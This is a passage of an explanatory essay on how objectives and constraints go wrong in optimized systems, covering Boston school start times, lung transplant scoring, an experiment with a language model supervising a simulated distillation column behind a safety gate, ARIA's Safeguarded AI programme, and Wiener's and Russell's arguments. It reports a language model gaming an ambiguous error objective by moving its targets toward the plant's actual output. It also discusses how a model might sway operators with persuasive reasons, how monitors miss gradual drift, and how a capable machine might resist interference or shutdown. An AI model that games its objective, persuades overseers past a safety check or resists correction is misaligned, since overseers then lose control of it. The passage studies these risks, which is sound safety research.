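where a(i, s) is 1 if school i starts at time s and 0 if it does not. C estimates the transport cost of a pair of schools, which is low when a bus can finish one run in time for the other. The term w holds everything else the district cares about, such as a penalty for a high school that starts before 8 a.m. If each of 125 schools could start at any of ten times, there would be 10^125 timetables. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore use local search, which repeatedly improves a timetable by changing part of it. It finds good timetables but does not prove that no better one exists.

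The district set the goals. It wanted teenagers to start later, because research links later starts to better learning, and fewer young children to leave school after 4 p.m. It also wanted to spread early starts more evenly among racial groups and to control transport costs.

The reported savings came from the bus routes, since the new start times never took effect. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings at $5 million a year, with 50 fewer buses. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the summer 2017 change as a 7 percent reduction in the fleet.

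### The timetable of December 2017

The Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the change on December 6, 2017. The new timetable would have changed start times at 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). It would have raised the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who start at or after 8 a.m. from 27 percent to more than 94 percent (Associated Press, 2017). Some elementary schools would have started about two hours earlier. According to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, some younger students would have started as early as 7:15 a.m. and finished as early as 1:15 p.m.

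Parents objected that they could not leave work in the early afternoon and would have to pay for more after-school care. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, one father said a 2 p.m. dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to return to work. Within days the district said it was reconsidering. On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable. He wrote in a letter, quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended." The district kept using the routing program, and K-12 Dive reported in 2019 that the MIT team was still working on its buses.

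On one reading, the objective left out a cost that mattered greatly to families. Chang's letter supports this reading by suggesting that the district had not expected so much disruption. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) shows one way to include such a cost. It measures the harm to a school as the absolute change in its start time and minimizes the largest such change. But this measure treats the existing timetable as the baseline, so it protects the families whom that timetable already suits.

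The other reading starts from that baseline. Chang told a mostly white group of parents that the old timetable favored white children, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). In elementary schools, 10 percent of white students started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 percent of Black students and 27 percent of Latino students. Under the new timetable, just under half of each group would have started that early. Some children had always had to start early because of the bus budget, and the computed timetable made this obvious.

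The trade-off was real, but the new timetable was a questionable answer to it. It equalized the groups by giving more children in every group, including Black and Latino children, an early start. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reported that the Boston NAACP (a civil rights group) and others said the changes would disproportionately harm families of color. Many of the people that the district's measure of fairness was meant to help did not accept it. A count of early starts cannot settle that dispute, because a 7:15 bell counts the same for a parent with flexible hours as for one who works a fixed shift.

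Bertsimas pointed to a different difficulty, telling K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." That is probably true, but the parents knew their own working hours, which were not among the solver's inputs. Their protest also restored a timetable that Chang still described as containing "institutional inequities," and the families it served badly had to keep living with it.

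### A score for every lung candidate

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could medically receive them, and their hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Under the old rules, the computer sorted patients into groups, such as those with the same blood type as the donor at hospitals within 250 nautical miles, and used a medical score only to rank patients within each group. A very sick patient one mile outside a boundary therefore came after a much healthier one inside it.

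On March 9, 2023, OPTN replaced the groups with a single score of up to 100 points. A patient's score is Σ W·R, where the weight W is the most points an attribute can earn and the rating R, between 0 and 1, depends on the patient. People make the difficult choices in advance, when they set the weights and the rating formulas, and the computer then only adds up the points and sorts the patients.

HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* uses hypothetical patients as worked examples. The table shows two of them under the current weights, alongside the original weights of March 2023. Points are rounded.

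| Attribute | Weight, March 2023 | Weight, May 2026 | Patient aged 16 | Patient aged 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 | 0.17 | 3.23 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | 21.34 | 16.42 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 2.11 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 0.45 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 | 4.67 | 0.86 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 | 18.89 | 0 |
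| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 | 0 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 | 13.14 | 12.89 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 67.64 | 40.69 |

The younger patient is 91 centimeters tall and the older one 195, so they are unlikely to compete for the same lungs, but comparing their scores shows the effect of the weights. Without a transplant, the older patient can expect to live 200 days of the coming year and the younger one 347. That difference in urgency is worth about three points, while being under 18 is worth almost nineteen, a ratio that isn't determined by any medical fact.

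OPTN used several methods to choose the weights. Valapour et al. report that it ran multiple rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers from people's choices how much they value each attribute. In 2020 it also invited the public to compare the goals in pairs. If there were only two goals, for example, and someone considered urgency three times as important as distance, the implied weights would be 75 and 25. The lung committee then simulated how different weights would affect patients. It tested weights of 10, 15 and 20 for distance, and counted urgency either equally with survival after a transplant or twice as heavily. OPTN adopted a weight of 10 for distance and equal weights for urgency and survival after a transplant.

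### The simulation without blood types

Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors. Patients with other blood types can receive type O lungs too. The old rules protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's own blood type. The new score replaced that priority with points for blood type.

Those points were far fewer than the weight of 5 suggests. The rating was (100^q − 1)/99, where q is the share of donors whom a patient's blood type rules out. This rating rises steeply as q approaches 1, which suits patients whose antibodies rule out 99 donors in 100. But blood type rules out at most half of donors, so a type O patient's rating was only 0.091, which gave 0.455 points when multiplied by 5. A type A patient received 0.0455 points.

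The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a government contractor, predicted more transplants for type O patients under every version of the score. It feared that more points would put other patients at a disadvantage. Swanner (2023) explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the predicted increase consisted of transplants that could not happen.

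The live allocation system screened out incompatible donors, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. The model people had used to choose the system's weights lacked this hard constraint, so testing the live system against its own rules would not have revealed the problem.

The committee had included transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan, and in July 2023 it received the first three months of results. Transplants for type O patients had fallen to 276, from 308 in the three months before the change, while transplants for every other blood type had risen. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants had dropped from 45.8 to 35.4 percent. The share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients had fallen from 86.3 to 67.5 percent. Hospitals had also noticed a growing queue of type O patients. While investigating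 why the results differed from the forecast, SRTR staff found the error in the simulation.

### Choosing new points

The committee's leaders reviewed eleven alternatives and passed six to the full committee. Two of the six based the points for type O on how sick recent recipients had been at transplant. One used the median for type O recipients, and the other used the 95th percentile for all recipients. The committee worried that these two formulas would leave it "chasing" solutions, because each correction would change the data used for the next, just as airlines' protection levels changed the data used for their forecasts. It preferred formulas based on the share of incompatible donors, which changes slowly.

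The chosen formula keeps the weight of 5 but scales q so that type O receives all 5 points, type B about 2.24 and type A about 0.30. A straight-line scale would have given types A and B more points, but lungs would have traveled an estimated median of 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 under the chosen formula.

In 2023 a patient's urgency was worth 25·(25^(1−d/365) − 1)/24 points, where d is the number of days the patient was expected to survive in the coming year without a transplant. Suppose a type O patient is expected to survive 300 days, and a type A patient at the same hospital is identical apart from blood type and expected survival. If both could receive the same type O lungs, the original score put the type A patient first when that patient was expected to survive 277 days or fewer. The corrected score lowers this threshold to 156 days. Some people would consider the lower threshold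 too generous to type O patients. A committee member said this seemed to be the main concern in the public comments, according to minutes published by OPTN (2023).

OPTN collected those comments over two weeks, though it usually allows at least 45 days. Its board approved the new points on September 22, 2023, and they took effect five days later.

### What the correction changed

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared the six and a half months before the correction with the six and a half months after it, adjusting for differences in urgency, height and other attributes. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 47 percent) but was still the lowest of any blood type. It went from 40 percent to 52 percent of the rate that comparable type A patients had before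 the correction.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start of the new score. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths on the waiting list, while type A and B patients together would have had 4.8 more deaths. Total deaths were about 105 either way. Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and all seven are affiliated with the SRTR, which had run the faulty simulation. If the estimate is right, the error changed which patients died but hardly changed how many, so an objective that counted only total deaths would not have revealed it.

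The new points also reduced the advantage of taller patients. Before the correction, a patient 175 centimeters tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 centimeters tall. Afterward the ratio was 1.42, although nobody had changed the points for height. In a composite score, extra points for one attribute reduce the influence of all the others.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review, finds that early national data show more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list overall under the score, but that type O patients remain at a disadvantage. Even before the blood-type correction, the unadjusted death rate among type O patients on the waiting list was about 32 percent lower than under the old rules, though their transplant rate was also about 15 percent lower.

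### The emergency change of 2026

OPTN changed the weights again after HRSA documented that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly placing lungs out of the ranked order. The lung committee had proposed a further improvement for type O patients. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the board told the committee to deal first with the logistical complexity that might be causing people to bypass the ranking. In November 2025 the board used its emergency powers to raise the weight for distance from 10 to 15 and cut the others proportionally. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and will expire after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently following public comment.

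The committee had voted unanimously against changing the points, according to minutes quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. In a February 2026 letter, the foundation (2026) said that modeling presented to the committee projected more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hard to match. It also argued that out-of-order placement had largely stopped by itself. RT Magazine reported on a study in which the new weights affected nearly 24 percent of the highest-priority patients, and type O patients lost more priority than others. The modeling and the study are forecasts, like the one that misled the committee in 2021, and the monitoring data will be more reliable.

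OPTN chose lungs as the first organ for a composite score and intended others to follow. The board's resolution applies to every active policy that gives points for distance, but the published changes concern only patients waiting for lungs or for a heart and lungs together.

### Who could see the mistake

Families in Boston could look up their school's new start time and see what it would mean at home, so they objected before any child had started at 7:15. The superintendent had the authority to withdraw the plan, and the schools could return to the old timetable. In lung allocation, a type O patient who waits another month cannot tell whether the score is the reason. Only a national count revealed the pattern, and the correction came 202 days after the score took effect and 76 days after the committee received that count. The network had to consult the public and test alternatives first,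 and only the board could approve the change.

Under the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, limits on risk would ideally come from collective deliberation. Both cases support involving the people who bear the risk, but they also show that agreement on general goals can leave much unsettled. Hardly anyone in Boston opposed more sleep for teenagers or a fairer spread of early starts, but conflict began when the district turned those goals into a bell time for each school. People who had agreed on an acceptable probability of harm from an AI system might likewise object once they learned who would be exposed to it.

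OPTN consulted far more systematically, and its stated aim of helping patients who are hard to match needed no correction, but the simulation used to predict the effects of each choice for the committee contained an error. People deliberating about a safety specification would also need a model to predict the consequences of a stricter or looser limit. If they used the same world model as the verifier, a single error in it could lead them to choose the wrong limit and cause the verifier to certify that the system meets it.

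The 2026 change raises a question about who should set the weights, which better models would not resolve. The board can legally overrule its expert committee and invite public comment after a change has taken effect. It may have had good reasons, since a ranking can't protect anyone if people bypass it. But the board used emergency powers to change weights that had come from years of comparisons and consultation, because it decided that another goal was more pressing.

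## Language models placed above controllers and solvers

The computers that planned Boston's school timetable and ranked lung patients worked only from numbers and formulas that people had entered. A language model, which learns from large amounts of human text, can also work from instructions in ordinary English. It could therefore choose targets for a controller, or turn a description of a problem into an objective and constraints for a solver, which people did in the earlier cases. Both jobs involve interpreting what somebody meant, and the controller or solver will carry out a wrong interpretation exactly as it would a right one.

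### A simulated distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid into a lighter and a heavier product by boiling it and condensing the vapor. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a language model in charge of a simulated column that control engineers often use as a test case. The top product should contain 99 percent of the light component and the bottom product 1 percent. The two are hard to control separately because correcting one upsets the other.

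Every five minutes, the language model receives a text listing the compositions, the feed conditions, the controller's settings and the accumulated error. It returns a target composition for each product and a short reason. It can change nothing else. Fixed rules reject impossible answers, such as a top target below the bottom one, and allow up to two revisions. To reach the targets, an ordinary controller then adjusts how hard the distillation column boils and how much condensed liquid flows back into it. The language model does the job that planners and economic optimizers do in a refinery.

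Rosenthal placed a gate between the language model and the controller that works like the monitor in a safety filter. It copies the present state of the simulated plant and runs the copy forward 30 minutes with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed does not change. It checks the result against nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the amount of liquid held at each end of the column, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators. If the copy breaks any constraint, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted and records the rejected proposal, the constraint that failed and the margin on all nine. The gate contains no learned component, so anyone with the simulator and the list of constraints can reproduce its decisions.

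Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- simple feedback loops, known as PID controllers, with fixed targets
- a linear MPC program
- the language model above the same MPC program
- the language model above the MPC program, with the gate

The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model whose weights are public. Each run lasted one simulated hour, or twelve decisions, and Rosenthal repeated each test ten times because the language model's answers vary.

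### Better at reaching a target, worse at holding it

The main comparison left out the gate and used 16 combinations of feed flow and composition away from the column's normal conditions. Rosenthal scored each run by how far the products were from the specification and for how long, and compared the 95th percentile of these errors.

In one task, the column started with settings meant for the normal feed and had to reach the specification with a different feed. The language model's error was 58.6, compared with 162.1 for MPC alone. In the other task, the column started on specification and had to stay there when the feed changed. The language model's error was 3.90, compared with 0.38 for MPC alone.

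According to Rosenthal, the MPC program relies on a linear approximation of the column, which becomes unreliable far from the conditions it describes. The language model can help there by choosing new targets, but where the approximation is good, the MPC program needs no help and the language model mostly adds errors.

The evidence that the language model did better in the first task is weaker than the evidence that it did worse in the second. Rosenthal gave the MPC program fixed weights and did not test a nonlinear version or one that changes its settings with the operating conditions, either of which might have closed the gap. About 416 of DeepSeek's 800 runs on the first task also failed. If the comparison covers only the runs that finished, it may overstate how well the language model did.

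A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, finished only 33 of 800 runs on the first task. It finished 653 on the second task, with an error about 1.7 times that of MPC. Two other language models could not follow the required output format at all. The evidence that language models are worse than MPC at holding a target therefore comes from two models, and the size of the difference varied greatly between them.

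Rosenthal also tested the column at its normal operating point. These are the median errors for the language model, without the gate, and the reference errors for the ordinary controllers:

| Change in the feed | PID alone | MPC alone | Language model above MPC | Language model above PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
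| Light component up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Light component down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

The last column shows the results of putting a language model directly above a plant's simple controllers, which would avoid the expense of MPC. The plant would have done better with its targets unchanged. Even above MPC, the language model improved on the controller in only one of the four cases.

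### An objective with two readings

When the feed flow was already high and then rose by another 20 percent, the language model abandoned the specification in six of ten runs. As the bottom product became less pure, the model moved its target toward the composition the column was producing. In one case the bottom product was heading toward 69 percent light component instead of 1 percent.

Rosenthal instructed the language model to minimize the accumulated error. He meant the error measured from the specification, but his instructions also allowed it to be measured from the target. If the specification is 1 percent and the column is producing 4 percent, the error from the specification is 3 percentage points whatever the target is, but the language model can eliminate the error from the target by changing the target to 4 percent.

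He then added one clarifying instruction and ran the test again without the gate. None of the ten runs abandoned the specification, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126. The same instruction also eliminated the problem at another operating point, where five of ten runs had drifted similarly. These are small samples from one language model, but they suggest that the wording was mainly at fault.

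The gate was less effective than the clearer instruction. With the original wording, it reduced the median error to 0.486. It also cut the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77, so it prevented the worst outcomes. But it evaluated each proposal as if the language model would make no further changes. If the limit is 3 percent and the target for the bottom product creeps from 1 percent to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, each step looks safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepts it. When it blocks a proposal of 3.5, it returns to 2.5, the last target it accepted, not to 1. In the experiment, none of the runs that Rosenthal checked came back to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification before the hour ended.

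### A limit in the wrong place

Rosenthal then ran the gated system 200 times across four operating points. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because it predicted that the purity of the top product would exceed its upper limit of 99 percent. The specification for purity was also 99 percent, and after most feed changes the purity settled slightly above the MPC program's target, by at most 0.063 percentage points. The gate therefore predicted a violation even when the language model proposed exactly the right targets.

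In 221 cases, the gate blocked a proposed target that matched the specification and replaced it with an earlier target that also matched it. At one operating point, where the ungated language model had never drifted, the first proposal failed and the gate had no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended immediately. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a product a few hundredths of a point too pure would be dangerous.

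In another 318 cases, the gate usefully replaced a proposal that was off specification. For example, when the feed flow fell by 20 percent at the normal operating point, the median error dropped from 0.198 to 0.061. But the gate blocked eleven of the twelve proposals in each of those runs, so the improvement came from removing the language model's influence.

Rosenthal recommends setting the target a little below the limit, as refinery engineers would have done, but he did not test this. Before the runs, he predicted in writing that the gate would almost never intervene at the normal operating point, and he was wrong in three of the five scenarios there. A target of 99 percent and a limit of 99 percent each look reasonable in isolation, but Rosenthal did not foresee how they would interact.

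### What the simulation leaves out

The gate makes its predictions with an exact copy of the plant, so it can be wrong about later changes in the feed or later proposals, but never about how the column responds. A real gate would rely on an imperfect plant model and on sensors that drift, and Rosenthal's statistics cannot show how much protection would remain. The gate detected 100 percent of unsafe proposals, but he warns against treating this as a success, because the same calculated margins determined both which proposals counted as unsafe and which ones the gate blocked.

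The simulation also has no operators. On a real site, operators might clamp the limits, switch off the gate after a series of pointless blocks, or be persuaded by the language model's reasons. The gate checks the two target values but not the reasons. Unlike the simplex method, a language model can produce arguments, and it may have learned a good deal about which ones people accept. The experiment did not test this ability, since nobody had to approve the targets.

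### When a language model writes the problem

A language model could also write an optimization problem and leave conventional software to solve it and control the plant. A formulation that makes the solver return the best answer to a slightly different problem is more dangerous than one that makes it crash, because the error is harder to notice.

Suppose a company describes its battery as follows: it holds up to 40 MWh, it can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW, and it loses a fifth of the energy it buys. The company wants as much profit as possible. For a single hour with price p and s MWh already stored, a language model might write:

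- maximize p(d − c)
- subject to 0 ≤ c ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 10
- 0 ≤ s + 0.8c − d ≤ 40

Here c is the energy bought and d the energy sold, in MWh. Every number in the description appears correctly, but the formulation does not encode the word "or", so it allows the battery to charge and discharge at the same time.

The omission makes no difference at ordinary prices. With 20 MWh stored and a price of $40, the best plan is to sell 10 MWh for $400. Buying at the same time would only cost money, so the solver does not do it. Comparing this answer with the correct one would not reveal the omission.

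Suppose the battery is full and the price falls to −$30, so the market pays people to take power. The battery has no room to charge, and selling would cost money, so it should do nothing. The solver instead buys 10 MWh and sells 8 at the same time, which a single battery with one grid connection cannot do. The purchase adds 8 MWh after losses and the sale removes 8, so the battery stays full and the company earns $60 for wasting 2 MWh.

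An operator who saw both instructions would notice the mistake. If the software passed on only the net amount, it would command a full battery to take in another 2 MWh, and the main sign of the mistake might be a missing $60. A verifier that checked the schedule against the formulation would not catch it, because the schedule satisfies every constraint in the formulation.

The repair needs one more variable, z, which is 1 when the battery charges and 0 when it discharges, and two tighter limits, c ≤ 10z and d ≤ 10(1 − z). Someone who knows batteries could add these in a minute, but anyone else would need a test case with a negative price to see the problem, and would first have to realize that negative prices matter. The doctor who gave Dantzig his diet had never stated a limit on salt, whereas this company did state its constraint and the translation left it out. Rosenthal's instruction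 failed differently, because no translation could have settled what "error" referred to without someone asking him.

### The gatekeeper thesis of 2024

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which ARIA backs with £59 million, was originally meant to use AI models both to write formal problems and to act on the solutions. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, set out the plan in his 2024 programme thesis. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits.

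The gatekeeper would use adapted versions of the most capable AI models to help human experts write a mathematical model of the setting and a specification of what is safe. These AI models would also search for proofs that a controller meets the specification, and a small, trusted program would check the proofs. Developers would train a version of such an AI model to be a controller that is easier to verify.

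Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that fails to prevent an accident does not violate this rule. The developers of Auto GCAS made a similar choice when they ranked doing no harm above preventing crashes. For a power grid, however, somebody would have to define doing nothing. It could mean leaving every plant at its last setting or handing control to the staff, and the choice affects which harms count.

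The thesis listed electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks as areas for a first demonstration. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle, that were predictable enough to model, and that had an existing controller for comparison. These conditions are sensible for a first test and resemble those under which control engineering already works well. A successful demonstration would be weaker evidence about settings where people disagree about what counts as harm.

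He also aimed to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI systems only with quantitative guarantees. He thought they might agree if they believed that such systems could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organization for the machine-learning work. According to its funding page, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It canceled the strand before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the required abilities without special funding. He had thought it more likely than not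 that ARIA would select no team.

Ammann, who has since replaced him as programme director, describes the new plan in version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026. The £18 million moves to tooling, meaning software and theory that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people inspect them. ARIA's list of funded projects includes 22 on theory. One aim of this work is a common format for *certificates*, pieces of evidence that a simple program can check quickly. The barrier functions used in safety filters are one kind of certificate.

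The first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to the programme's main page, ARIA canceled its planned second call for applications involving physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. One reason it gives is that the old plan assumed dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Energy dispatch and industrial process control remain on Ammann's list of possible applications for when the tools are more mature.

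Cybersecurity has practical advantages as a starting point. Ammann points to a US military research program in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines. One of these was a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple adds that researchers get results sooner in information technology. He favored demonstrating a verified firewall that would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The funding call requires teams to state which attacks they assume, and a separate team will try to break what they build. This resembles Stroeve's advice to test collision avoidance systems with models that their designers did not use.

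A proof about a program also needs less of a world model than a proof about a grid, because the program's code is available in full, while a grid's behavior also depends on weather, equipment and customers. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a power system, let alone of the people who use it.

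### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

For automated physical systems, Ammann keeps the F-16's pattern of main controller, monitor and backup. The certificate would cover the behavior of all three together, including their performance and safety. According to the 2024 thesis, the main controller can be a powerful neural network that performs well in typical conditions, while the backup trades some performance for stronger guarantees across a wider range of conditions. The monitor can be a verifier fast enough to check decisions as the system makes them. It can also watch for errors in the world model, as the guaranteed-safe AI paper suggests.

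Compared with this pattern, Rosenthal's experiment has a monitor but a weak backup. Unlike the F-16's recovery maneuver, the gate's fallback only repeats an earlier target, which may itself have drifted, and the first decision has no fallback. To certify the whole system, someone would have to prove that the backup is safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. An attempt at that proof would have failed here, and Rosenthal would have learned about the missing fallback before any run.

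Ammann also writes that as AI systems take over the work of proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions," so people must understand and audit these carefully. The distillation experiment supports her claim. The gate applied its constraints correctly every time, but most of its interventions came from a badly placed limit.

Ammann wants tools that help people state goals they have never written down, and that show them hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. Such a tool might have shown Rosenthal a run in which the gate blocked its own specification, or asked the battery's owner about negative prices. She hopes that a small human team could then oversee a much larger number of AI agents. But AI systems would help choose which cases the team sees, and Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how reliable and well aligned those systems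 are. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

A correct proof can also be about the wrong system. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system the company actually runs.

### Results from the funded projects

The programme's control and operations projects have so far produced more methods and models than measured improvements in running systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine projects that ARIA funded for applications. One aims to use probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification tool, to calculate guarantees for AI systems that analyze business processes.

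The other, SAGEflex, concerns the British electricity grid, which will soon include millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. A central optimizer like the ones that schedule power plants would struggle to direct them all. The Oxford team wants each device to learn to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. The team says grid operators have not adopted such methods because the methods lack safety guarantees, and it plans to supply specifications, test problems and software.

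The project page for PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two outputs from 2026. One uses machine learning to adjust the power use of AI data centers so that they help keep the grid's frequency stable. The other, *GradMAP* by Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), presents a training method that gives each device its own neural network, which uses only local measurements and does not communicate with other devices. The training includes a model of the electricity network, so the devices can learn to respect its physical limits. It does not prove that they always will, so a guarantee would require a separate certificate.

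A third project covers pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team, led by the software company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. HASH said in May 2026 that it was developing and testing systems with industrial partners, but it gave no figures for costs, delays or errors. It also said it would keep working on AI that builds world models, which it considers important even though the new thesis gives it less emphasis.

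ARIA is letting the existing projects run to their scheduled end and may extend a few of them. The programme finishes at the end of 2027. If none of these projects reaches a working grid or supply chain by then, the programme's main practical test will have been on software, and ARIA will have stopped the larger trial on physical systems before anyone learned whether it would work.

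## Arguments over extending the engineering record to advanced AI

The case for extending control engineering to advanced AI still rests largely on argument, because ARIA canceled its larger trial on physical systems. One of the oldest objections comes from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### The purpose put into the machine

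Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt. He warned that people who use such a machine need to be certain that they have given it a goal they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." The owner of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might pursue a win on points even if that meant losing the country.

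Wiener's warning depends on speed and information as well as on purpose. He compared a badly informed overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch is little help to an overseer who doesn't know when to press it. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and Wiener thought that people might understand a machine's methods only long after it had finished the job, whereas Dantzig had a whole day to think about each menu.

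Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applies the warning to what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and a machine finds the actions that should best achieve it. Control theory, operations research and AI all follow this model. Russell argues that outside the laboratory people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine does more harm when its objective is wrong.

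A hypothetical version of Wiener's factory shows how this can happen. Suppose the factory can sell up to 10,000 bottles a day at 15 cents each. The furnace costs $300 a day to run, and each bottle costs another 7 cents to make. The owner tells a program to maximize output. If the machinery can make 8,000 bottles a day, the factory earns $340 a day, and if it can make 10,000, the factory earns $500, so the objective seems sound. If the machinery can make 30,000, the factory loses $900 a day under the same program because 20,000 bottles go unsold.

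Russell also expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help it achieve the objective. The bottle program can't do either, since its only output is the number of bottles to make.

An engineer could reply that people have been correcting faulty objectives for decades. Anne Dantzig capped the bran, and analysts raised the penalty for reversed advice in ACAS X. But in both cases people noticed the fault in time, and the solver could not stop them from fixing it. Wiener and Russell fear that these conditions will disappear, so the engineering record does not refute their argument.

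### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues study *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to learn the goal from what the person does.

Uncertainty about what its owner wants can give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot calculates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would gain nothing by letting her decide.

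The benefit also depends on her judgment. If she decides wrongly with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e. Once e exceeds 0.4, the robot gets a better expected result by ignoring her. The robot therefore needs a model of how her choices relate to her wishes, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such models are hard to get right. Even unlimited data of most kinds on people's behavior would fit several sets of preferences.

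Russell is nevertheless a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, which proposes that people write formal specifications. Its first argument for taking AI risk seriously is the gap between what people specify and what they intend, which is also Russell's diagnosis. The paper includes his research in the guaranteed-safe family and suggests assistance games as one source of specifications. For example, a verifier might check that a system provably benefits the person it plays with.

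The paper also uses specifications mainly as limits, whereas the standard model uses an objective as a goal. A mistaken goal affects every plan, because the machine optimizes for the wrong thing. A mistaken limit may forbid something harmless, which makes the system less useful, or fail to forbid something harmful. That failure does damage only if the system's plans include the harmful action, so the risk depends on what else the system is optimizing.

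### Limits that a system can fully meet

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a specification assigns each AI system a score between 0 and 1, and the system passes if its score falls in a permitted range. Because a system can fully meet such a requirement, they expect less pressure to optimize.

The permitted range limits what the machine does more than the upper bound of 1 does. If a machine has to keep a vault shut for a year, its probability of success cannot exceed 1, but a machine that maximizes this probability can always add another lock to raise it from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent. If the machine only has to reach 99.9 percent, it can stop there.

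The system will stop only if it has nothing else to maximize, and the paper does not require that. One of the paper's examples is a data center manager trained for "optimal allocation within economic, legal, and security constraints." Such a system can meet every constraint and still have a reason to look for a better allocation.

The bottle factory shows what may go wrong. Suppose the owner stops maximizing output and instead requires at least 10,000 bottles a day at no more than 10 cents each. Making exactly 10,000 costs $1,000 and meets both limits. Making more also meets them, because the furnace cost is spread over more bottles. If the program must also minimize the cost per bottle, it makes 30,000 at 8 cents each, and the factory again loses $900 a day. A verifier would approve this plan. The owner could add a limit of 20,000 unsold bottles in the warehouse, but the program would then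 fill the warehouse to 20,000, just as a refinery's optimizer runs the plant up to its limits.

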